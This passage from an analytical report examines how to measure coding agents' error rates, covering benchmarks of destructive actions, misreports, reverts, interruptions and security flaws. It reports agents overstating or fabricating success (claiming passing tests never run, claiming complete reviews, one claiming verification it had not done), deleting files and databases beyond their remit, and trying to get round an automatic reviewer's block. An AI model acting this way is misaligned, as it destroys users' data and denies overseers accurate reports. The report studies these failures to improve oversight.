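| The task contains a user's own changes, planted where the agent could overwrite them | About 17% overwrote them |
| An automatic reviewer has just blocked the agent's command | 5% tried to get round the block |
| Office tasks with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions | 2.9% took a destructive action |
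| The same office tasks, with a policy that tells the agent when to ask first | 0.0% took a destructive action |
| Ordinary internal coding tasks, simulated | 0.135% received a flag at level 3 or above |

(The 17% assumes that the model's score of 0.83 for avoiding overwrites is the share of tests it passed.)

The first five rows are benchmark rates. Each benchmark starts with a situation that invites the error, so estimating a base rate would require knowing how often real sessions reach that situation. The failures also differ in severity, because the test with warnings mainly covers low-stakes cases, most of which would not receive a level 3 flag.

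Benchmark rates can also change quickly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in live systems: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that newer models handle the tested situations better, but destructive errors in real use may not have fallen as much, because users may also have given the newer models longer jobs and more access.

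*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests for a wider range of violations on about 7,400 tasks, built largely from 115 real code repositories. In some tasks, the agent has to write a missing function. In others, it has to delete a file, remove one that doesn't belong, or move a function to another file. In a third group, it has to run or test code. The benchmark uses eleven measures of whether the agent broke a boundary, for example by changing files it had no reason to touch or altering the computer's set-up.

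The study's summary reports that agents unintentionally modified users' input in up to 50.5% of cases. That figure matches the result for one agent, smolagents running GPT-5, on function-writing tasks. On those tasks, the measure compares only the docstring, a short description of what the function does. Rewording the docstring would count as a violation, although many developers wouldn't care.

Unrequested deletion is closer to a consequential error. A program checks for it by comparing the repository's files before and after the agent's work. Smolagents with GPT-5 deleted at least one file without being asked in 24% of runs on the file-management tasks, and in none on the function-writing tasks.

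The combined rate therefore depends almost entirely on the mix of tasks. If half of an agent's jobs were file-management tasks like these, it would delete unrequested files in 12% of jobs. If one in 100 were, the figure would be 0.24%. The benchmark doesn't show which mix is realistic, because its designers chose the tasks to expose violations. The measure also counts a deleted file the same whether or not a developer could restore it from Git in seconds.

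The published results cover older models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Coder-30B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code), so they may overstate how often current agents make these mistakes.

Do and colleagues also tested a set of guidelines and purpose-built tools for handling files and code. The combination cut the average violation rate by 52% for smolagents and 32% for another agent, OpenHands. But the average weights all 11 measures equally, so an agent could lower its average by leaving more docstrings alone while still deleting as many files as before.

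A company could run the same file comparison at the end of each real session and have staff review a random sample of the deletions to see which ones the user had wanted. This would avoid the main weakness of the real-use estimate, which is that it depends on developers noticing and complaining about losses. The check would miss damage to databases and other external systems unless the company also recorded their state. Five of the 11 severe episodes in Tang and colleagues' study occurred in such systems.

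## How often do agents misreport what they did?

An agent's closing message, which developers rely on, is often wrong. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 22.58% of breakdowns involved a misreport, more than twice the share that involved overreach.

### Four forms of misreport

Most misreports claim success that the agent hasn't checked. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them, and 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that hung on startup and tested it against a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, which the test didn't cover. The plugin still hung on the user's next attempt.

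Agents also claim that tests passed when the tests failed or never ran. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a session in which the agent wrote "All tests pass" although its commands had only searched the test files for text. This form is less common, since only 6.2% of the claims in Yang and colleagues' collection misstated the outcome of a check. Sometimes the agent does run a test, but on code that differs from its final version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run.

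A message can also mislead by omission, for example by describing a repair but not mentioning a deleted folder. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission should count as an error only when the user would want to know what was left out, such as a destructive command. Across 5,115 real sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agent's final message referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims.

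Finally, an agent can give a wrong account after an incident, which can lead the user to try the wrong fix. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. Yang and colleagues found that in 7.4% of the claims they classified, the agent had presented a guess about a cause as fact.

### False statements and intent to deceive

An agent can misreport in any of these ways without meaning to mislead. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as an overclaim if the agent's own transcript contradicts it, whatever the reason. This rule is sensible because logs rarely show why an agent misreported. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 48.17% of the misreports they found.

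A model's written reasoning sometimes helps show whether a false report was deliberate. OpenAI reports that, while its staff were using it, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. The script had inserted the expected answer. This is stronger evidence of deception than a false closing message, but it depends on an automatic monitor's reading of the case. In some of OpenAI's tests with broken tools, by contrast, the model's reasoning included a plan to disclose the problem, but the model then presented unverified work as finished.

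Researchers can estimate how often agents make false statements, but not yet how often they lie, because most public logs contain too little of the agents' reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection include any reasoning, with a median length of 40 characters.

### Eighteen misreports per 100 sessions

Tang and colleagues report misreports as a share of breakdowns, and simple arithmetic turns this into a rate per session:

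16,118 breakdowns × 22.58% ÷ 20,574 sessions ≈ 18 misreports per 100 sessions

The share of sessions with a misreport could be lower than 18%, because one session can contain several. If every affected session had two, the share would be 9%. It could also be much higher than 18%, because the study counts a misreport only if the developer objected to it.

In 27.56% of the misreports, or about 5 per 100 sessions, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by saying it had met a condition when it hadn't. These cases are particularly serious because the false report hides the broken instruction.

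Misreports make up a larger share of breakdowns on the command line than in code editors, but this doesn't mean that command-line agents misreport more often:

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports as a share of breakdowns | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Misreports per 100 sessions (arithmetic) | 17 | 18 |
| Misreports per 100 turns (arithmetic) | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Misreports also grew as a share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026. As with broken instructions, this doesn't show that agents misreported more often, because breakdowns per turn fell. The rise is not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone, so it may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions in later months.

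### Comparing claims with the trace

A better measurement would not wait for developers to complain. It would compare the agent's messages with the trace:

1. List every claim in the message that a record could confirm or refute, such as an edited file, a test result, a number or a completed deployment.
2. Find the tool result that would support each claim. It must concern the same file, the same version and the same system. For a claim that the agent did *not* do something, search for any tool call that did it.
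3. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. Set it aside as unresolved if the necessary records are missing.
4. Work in the other direction too. List the destructive or outward-facing actions in the trace and check whether the message mentions each one, because a search that starts from the claims can't find omissions.

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to fix the rounding of discounts in an online shop. The agent edits the discount file and runs the 48 tests, and two fail. It edits the file again but doesn't rerun the tests. It deletes a folder of old price lists that it takes for clutter. Then it tries to upload its work to the team's server, which rejects the upload. Its closing message makes four claims:

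| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I corrected the rounding in the discount file" | Two edits to that file's rounding code | Supported |
| "All 48 tests pass" | Two failures, but in an earlier version of the code | Unsupported |
| "I uploaded the change" | The server's rejection | Contradicted |
| "I didn't touch the database settings" | No tool call that changed them | Supported |

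The claim about the tests is unsupported rather than contradicted because the second edit might have fixed both failures. Under this report's definition, one of the message's four claims (25%) is a misreport. Under Yang and colleagues' broader definition, which includes unsupported claims, two are (50%). Neither count includes the deleted folder, which only the fourth step would reveal.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a live service as "deployed and healthy". A health check had run, but on an older version, and the new one had not started. A program that searched the trace for the word "healthy" without checking the version would have marked the claim as supported.

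The comparison also assumes that tool results are accurate. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines software that omits or misstates something when it converts a tool's result into the text an agent reads, such as the fact that a search covered only some of the files. An agent that repeats such a result makes a false claim that the trace appears to support.

People and models can both mislabel agents' claims. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, provisionally flagged 15 messages as overclaims and later overturned two. One of those two had been confirmed as an overclaim before a later reading showed that the message began by saying the work was not done. Models can be much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match, and it agreed with a human reader on only 55 of 99. In 37 of the 44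 disagreements, the model accepted the agent's claim and the human didn't.

### Rates in real use

The best measurement of this kind comes from Yang and colleagues, who sampled one report from each of several hundred real SWE-chat sessions. One researcher compared the claims with the records, and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers do not present this as an estimate for the whole collection, partly because they could not resolve every claim.

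The rate per claim is lower. Yang and colleagues' published accuracy figures for their detector imply, by my calculation, that about 21% of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 35.3% of claims unsupported in the same collection of sessions, but they draw no conclusions from that figure because their model was so unreliable. They think the figure is too low because the model tended to favour the agent.

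Reports with an unfaithful claim are at least twice as common as misreports that drew an objection (37 per 100 reports compared with 18 per 100 sessions), so developers probably object to fewer than half of them. Some go unnoticed, and others are too minor to mention. For instance, one agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more items. Because the 37% figure includes minor errors like this, it is too high as a rate of consequential misreports. The claims that users challenged were often quick to sort out, taking a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, though one in ten took more than 32 minutes.

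Misreports are common enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier to work well. Yang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful ones. If a company used it on similar sessions, misjudging the false positive rate by one percentage point would move the corrected estimate only from about 21% to 20%. But the detector's accuracy on private company code is unknown, and Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of its errors.

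### Rates in tests and simulations

How often agents misreport in benchmarks depends heavily on the task. Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to describe the scope of their review. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full, and a file counted as read if the agent read even one distinctive line of it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

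Which model looks more honest depends on whether omissions count as misreports. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of 100 runs, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Grok failed to mention the gap in its review in another 54 runs, compared with 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol, bringing the totals to 62 and 56.

Other tests found much lower rates. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Twelve clean runs rule out only rates above about 22%, but the result suggests that agents misreport small jobs less often than long reviews.

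| Source | Setting | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Real use | Misreport that the developer objected to | About 18 per 100 sessions (arithmetic) |
| Yang and colleagues | Real use | Report with at least one unfaithful claim | 37% of 435 reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | Test | False claim of a complete file review | 36% of 1,140 runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | Test | The same, or a gap left unmentioned | 55% of 1,140 runs (arithmetic) |
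| *AgentSWE* | Test | Edited agent whose account its own logs contradict in at least one case | 13 of 33 runs |

AI companies' system cards provide less evidence. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent the completion of its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, based on simulated replies in real ChatGPT conversations. This relative change in chat doesn't show how often coding agents misreport their work. For coding, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among behaviours that are usually low severity, so most misreports would not appear in the level 3 flags it used to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's recent system cards also score "false completion claims", in evaluations the company runs itself.

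### Effects on other error counts

Misreports make other errors harder to count, because a user who believes the work went well has little reason to check it. Suppose two agents each destroy data in 10 of every 100,000 sessions, but one mentions the loss in nine of those sessions and the other in two. If developers complain only about losses the agent mentions, a study of complaints will find nine errors for the first agent and two for the second, making the less honest agent look more than four times as safe.

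False claims also spread into records that other people and agents rely on. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10, and someone had to correct both the conversation and the project's status file. An agent that delegates work may also pass on a helper agent's false claim. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can do this without checking the claim.

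A company therefore can't solve the problem by asking its agents to log their own mistakes. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a version of this by having a model fill in a structured record of its work alongside its answer. The record largely repeated the account in the answer, so it added little as a check. This was one case study, and a model trained to report its errors separately might do better.

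The logs agents write may be especially unreliable when a job doesn't go as planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of work in its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. Anyone counting errors should therefore start from the tool calls that the surrounding software records as they happen, and check the agent's summary against them.

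## Do rejections, interruptions and reverts reveal the error rate?

Comparing an agent's claims with its trace requires careful reading, which few companies can do for every session. But coding products already record many user reactions, such as refusing a command, stopping the agent mid-task or undoing its work. If these reactions became more common whenever serious errors did, a company could use them to track the errors without reading any sessions.

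A leading indicator is a frequent event that gives early warning of a rarer one. To give early warning of serious errors, an event has to happen often, be recorded automatically, and rise and fall with the serious error rate. Changes in frequent events take far less data to detect. As calculated earlier, detecting a fall from 3 to 1.5 errors per 10,000 sessions takes about 157,000 sessions of each product, whereas detecting a fall in a signal from 10% to 5% of sessions takes about 430. Most user reactions are frequent and easy to log, so the main question is whether they rise and fall with serious errors, since people also refuse, interrupt and undo things for other reasons.

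### Rejected prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post on its new default. Neither figure is an error rate. A user may refuse a harmless command because she would rather run it herself, or reject a sensible plan because she had something else in mind. The gap between them probably has more to do with how carefully people read plans and prompts than with where agents go wrong.

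In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that rejection counts can miss most dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers caught just six that the check had allowed.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own data, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because poor human review supports its decision to remove most prompts. The 13.6% is therefore a doubtful estimate of the share of dangerous commands that a developer would catch on her own live system. But even if she caught three times as many as the testers, she would still approve more than half, so a session without rejections is weak evidence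 that nothing dangerous happened.

Rejections are also a poor guide to changes in how often agents propose something dangerous. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 prompts do so, and that users reject 13.6% of those and 3% of the rest. They would reject about 3,001 prompts in total. If there were ten times as many dangerous prompts, they would reject about 3,011. The difference would be hard to notice, particularly as users' attention changes too. After 50 or more prompts, testers rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands, which is hardly more than the share of ordinary commands that users reject in real use.

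Permission prompts are also becoming less common. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with no permission prompts at all, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps. The remaining prompts are an unrepresentative sample, so the rejection rate could rise or fall just because users changed their settings.

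Blocks by the automatic check could replace rejections as a signal. User fatigue doesn't affect them, and in the experiment the block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. But Anthropic keeps changing the check, and each change could alter the number of blocks even if the agents behave the same way.

### Interruptions and pushback

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, users with about ten Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

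Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when needed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Either way, interruptions could nearly double as a company's staff gain experience, even if its agents make the same mistakes as before.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 of them:

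| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% |

Most consequential errors would fall in the first two groups, but those groups also include cases where the user left something out of the request or got tired of waiting.

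Interruptions can fall as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A leading indicator of errors would show this pattern, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may have learned to give better instructions over the same months. The success rate also doesn't measure how often agents cause serious damage.

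Users complain far more often than they interrupt. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the public collection of coding sessions that several of the studies discussed earlier used. Developers opt in by installing a logging tool from the company Entire.io, which records their sessions and links them to the commits (batches of changes saved in the project's history) that follow. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls from more than 700 code repositories, though about 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own repositories.

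Users in this collection interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%. A model labelled the pushback, which consisted of corrections, rejections of the agent's work, and reports that something was broken. A model also rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so a typical complaint seems to be part of getting the work right. Pushback was most common, at 74% of prompts, in work on user interfaces and in debugging version-control records. People often need several attempts to get a screen looking the way they want, and very few of the failed attempts are dangerous.

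Some pushback does concern overreach. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a project's README, its introductory text file. The agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. But lasting damage is extremely rare among the complaints. With about 13 prompts per session, a 46% pushback rate means roughly six complaints per session. If these sessions caused hard-to-reverse damage as often as those in Tang and colleagues' study, about 5 times per 10,000 sessions, about one complaint in 12,000 would involve such damage. The two collections of sessions overlap, so this is a rough comparison of scale, not a second estimate of the damage rate.

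Interruptions are also an unreliable signal of destructive errors because they often come too late or not at all. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. A user watching the screen might have stopped it, but a user who was away would have left no interruption in the log.

### Undone and discarded work

Claude Code's rewind feature, which restores files from the snapshots described earlier, could provide a clearer signal, since a user who rewinds has looked at the result and decided against it. Anthropic's two posts on usage don't give the rate at which users rewind. Even if they did, rewinds would reveal least about the worst errors, since rewinding can't restore a lost live database.

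Baumann and colleagues measured something close to an undo rate for code. They replayed every edit an agent made, tagged each line it wrote, and checked which lines appeared in the developer's next commit. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived. Users deleted about 30%, and the agent or the user rewrote most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

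In the April 2026 release of the same collection, the survival figure was 44.3%, which Tang and colleagues cite as 44%. The change from the earlier release doesn't show that agents' errors fell by a quarter in five months, because the sample and the way developers used agents also changed. Between the two releases, the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. More developers had also started to let agents write practically all of their code, and in those sessions 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues suggest that such users may be checking less. The code these users accepted also had more security vulnerabilities per line.

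The measure also leaves out some of the worst sessions. A developer who abandons the agent's work entirely never commits anything, so the log is never collected. Deleted lines weren't necessarily wrong, either, since the developer might have asked for three versions of a page and kept one.

Researchers also track how soon agents' code is changed after a team merges it, but the results can depend heavily on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and varied the choices that earlier studies had made, such as how to trace a line through later edits. Code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. That fell to 3 of 22 when the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository not being independent, no more than when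 they shuffled the labels at random. Code written with more closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code, but its survival is little evidence of how much damage an agent did while writing it.

### Reverted and repaired changes

A revert is a new change that cancels an earlier one. It looks like a stronger sign of error than an edited line, because someone decided to remove the whole change after the team had accepted it.

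*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared revert rates for pull requests by five agents and by people on public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days, 11.5% of the merged human pull requests had a revert, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents' rates did not differ detectably from the human rate.

These percentages are approximate. Kraishan took the most heavily changed file in each pull request and searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert. He acknowledges that this misses code that people rewrite without mentioning a revert. As described, the method could also count a revert of someone else's change to the same file. The comparison with people is uneven too. The Codex figure covers 17,756 pull requests, but only 9,750 pull requests from all five agents combined came from the repositories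 that supplied the human ones. Many of Codex's therefore came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison, and some of those projects may have been less active.

Revert counts also miss changes that people repair instead of reverting. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) searched the same family of public data for follow-up fixes to merged agent pull requests. It found that 22.9% of them had a candidate fix, defined as a later pull request that was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files within 30 days. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of candidates by hand, and a model then judged whether each remaining candidate repaired the specific change. Only 4.5% of agent pull requests had a verified fix, so counting all candidates would have given a rate about five times as high.

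The two signals give different pictures of the same products:

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Codex had the lowest revert rate but the highest fix rate. This ranking isn't firm, because the studies used different selections of projects and the Claude Code fix rate comes from only 63 pull requests. But an agent could plausibly rank differently on the two measures, because teams can repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Agents make repairs easy, and 70% of the verified fixes to agents' work came from the same agent. If teams increasingly ask agents to fix their own mistakes, reverts could fall while mistakes stay as common.

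The same difficulty affects the best evidence from inside a company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, while the share that were reverts had fallen slightly. The researchers saw this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it does make a large rise in obviously broken code unlikely.

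The revert data are much weaker evidence about consequential errors. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so the firm had more reverts even though they made up a smaller share of pull requests. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. They also warn that counting reverts misses defects and incidents.

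People can only revert a problem they notice, and they were looking less closely. The share of the firm's pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew to cover about 84% of pull requests. A wider analysis of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, showed a similar trend. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI and to 46% on the others. A flat revert rate could therefore mean that quality held steady, or that errors increased while people caught a smaller share of them.

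Teams also revert sound work, for example because they merged a feature before the marketing department was ready or because it clashed with another team's change. Reasons like these are also common when teams reject agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, a 2026 study of 353 rejected agent pull requests, attributes only 35.7% of the rejections to a visible failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had other causes, and the rest had no visible reason.

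Reverting code also can't undo many consequential errors. Grigorev's agent destroyed a live platform with a single command, and no change to the code could restore the data. Reverting a commit that contains a password doesn't make the password secret again. A false statement in an agent's closing message isn't in the code, so there is nothing to revert.

Teams roll back a deployment by returning a live service to its previous version. A rollback is probably closer to real harm, because it usually means that something went wrong for users. But operators also roll back for slow pages or faulty hardware, and the record would not show whether an agent wrote the code at fault unless the company linked each release to its agent sessions. He et al. used code repositories and AI-tool logs, so their study has no rollback rate.

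### Testing the signals against confirmed harm

A company would have to identify serious errors in some other way before it could tell whether any of these signals tracks them. Tang and colleagues' 11 severe episodes can't be used to test pushback, for example, because the study included an episode only if the developer objected. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has a similar limitation, since nobody graded the sessions its pipeline didn't flag.

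Independent evidence of harm could come from restored backups, incident tickets, replaced passwords and complaints from the owners of affected systems. Railway, a hosting provider, now holds deletions for 48 hours, so each one a customer cancels is also a dated record of a possible mistake. Staff would then trace each confirmed loss to the session that caused it and ask the owner what the user had authorised.

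Researchers would next choose ordinary sessions for comparison, from the same projects and weeks, with similar lengths and the same permission settings. Otherwise, a signal might seem to predict harm only because it is common in long sessions. They should count only signals that occurred before anyone discovered the loss, because a furious message sent after the user notices a deletion gives no early warning.

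Suppose the company did this for 200 harmful sessions and 2,000 ordinary ones and got the invented results below. The last column assumes that 5 in every 10,000 sessions are harmful.

| Signal in the session | Harmful sessions | Ordinary sessions | Harmful per 10,000 sessions with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected prompt | 24% | 20% | 6 |
| Interruption | 45% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Block by the automatic check | 40% | 10% | 20 |

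Rejected prompts would be almost useless here. Blocks would be useful for choosing which sessions to review, because reviewers would find harm four times as often in sessions with a block as in a random sample. But 998 of every 1,000 sessions with a block would be harmless, and 60% of harmful sessions would have no block.

This comparison wouldn't show whether the signal changes with the error rate over time. To test that, the company could estimate the ratio of harm to blocks in the first half of a year, use it to predict the harm in the second half, and then count the actual losses. Ideally the period would include a new model or a change in permission settings, because a signal that works only while nothing changes isn't very useful. The test would need a lot of data because losses are rare. After any major change to the product, the company would have to estimate the ratio again.

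No single organisation seems well placed to do all of this. Anthropic doesn't see what happens after a session. A hosting provider can see which databases customers restored, but not the sessions that deleted them. An employer that runs its own systems could connect the two, though most employers would have too few losses to study. Neither the signals nor the recovery records would include harm that nobody has noticed, so whoever ran the test would still need people to read a random sample of sessions.

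## How often do coding agents cause security damage?

Software with a security flaw usually works, so users have little reason to complain. In an experiment described in Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, 44 professionals did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and many didn't notice that their solutions were still insecure. Counts based on complaints or reverts will therefore miss much of the security damage that agents do.

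### Flaws, leaks and weakened protections

Security damage includes three kinds of events that should be counted separately. An agent can commit vulnerable code, meaning code with a flaw that would let an outsider read, change or disable something. It can expose a private file or a secret such as a password or access key. It can weaken an existing protection, for example by loosening an access rule, switching off logging or removing a check.

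*VibeGuard* (2026) discusses a leak involving Claude Code in which the application code was sound. The error was in the packaging configuration, the settings that control how a release is put together, so a search for faulty application code would not have found it.

The right denominator also depends on the type of damage. Vulnerable code can be measured per line or merged change, and leaks per commit or release. Weakened protections are better measured per session, because an agent can turn off logging with one command and never commit anything.

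Attackers can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or a pull request, and the resulting harm also needs its own count. How often this harm occurs depends partly on how often agents encounter hostile material, so the natural denominator is sessions in which the agent read something an outsider wrote. A flaw that an agent writes by accident still counts as the agent's own mistake, even if a criminal later exploits it.

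Planted instructions seem to make up a small part of what developers report. Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, searched 1.1 million Reddit posts about AI-based code editors and similar tools. A model picked out 3,801 candidates, and two researchers read them all and kept 446 that reported, questioned or warned about a security or privacy problem. Of these, 297 concerned security:

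| What the posts describe | Share of the 297 security posts |
|---|---|
| Reading, changing or deleting files without permission | 43.1% |
| Effects on live systems or the computer itself, planted instructions, and general worries | 23.9% |
| Unsafe code | 18.2% |
| Ignoring the user's rules or permission settings | 16.5% |
| Risks from connected outside tools | 4.7% |

Some posts fall into two groups. Planted instructions account for 2.7% of posts, or about eight, and some of those are warnings, not reports of harm. Attackers are involved in a much larger share of the ROGUE-AI pool, which includes demonstrations by security researchers.

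Deleted files account for 28.3% of the security posts and vulnerable or malicious code for 9.8%. As with the GitHub complaints discussed earlier, these shares are not rates in real use, and they overrepresent errors that developers can see, since a missing folder is much easier to notice than a flaw in a login page.

### Vulnerable code in real projects

The most direct comparison of agents' and people's code comes from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues scanned each project before and after every commit with Semgrep, which checks code for patterns of known weaknesses without running it. They counted the warnings that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit changed.

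| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Developer and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent (at least 99% of lines) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Agent-written code drew about one new warning per 2,100 lines, compared with one per 8,300 for code that developers wrote themselves.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. A single Semgrep rule produced 33% of all new warnings. It flags automated build steps that refer to outside software by a label that its owner can later move to a different version. This is a real weakness, but the risk is remote. Baumann and colleagues don't break the warnings down by both rule and author, so the rule's effect on the comparison is unclear. The rates also aren't adjusted for the kind of project, and developers who let agents write everything may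 be building different kinds of projects.

Differences in commit size may also distort the comparison. The warning rate for all commits together was 0.13, which is possible only if agent-written commits supplied at most about 6% of the added lines. But agents wrote practically all the code in 41% of sessions, so the other commits must have been far larger on average, perhaps because some contained copied libraries or generated files. Such lines would lower the warning rate for developers without showing that they write safer code.

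A warning doesn't mean that damage occurred. Semgrep might flag a script that builds a command from user input, which is dangerous on a public website but usually harmless if only the developer runs the script. The published rates don't measure how many warnings an outsider could exploit.

Rates measured per file can sound much worse than rates per line. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools. SWE-chat's rate for agent-written code would produce about the same percentage if a typical file had 270 lines, so the two results may be close.

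Laboratory rates are higher still. *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a TechRadar article by one of Veracode's technology chiefs, reports that only about 55% of the results were secure when the company had AI models complete a set of coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models reached 70% or more. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a newer round of tests still found frequent failures and slow progress. These rates come from benchmark tasks that leave room for a flaw, and Veracode has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells security testing.

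*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in real projects and found 1,293, or 3.85%, whose main purpose was security, such as repairing a known flaw or adding a login check. The 3.85% is the share of pull requests meant to improve security, so it does not measure how often agents cause damage. The researchers did not assess whether the changes were correct.

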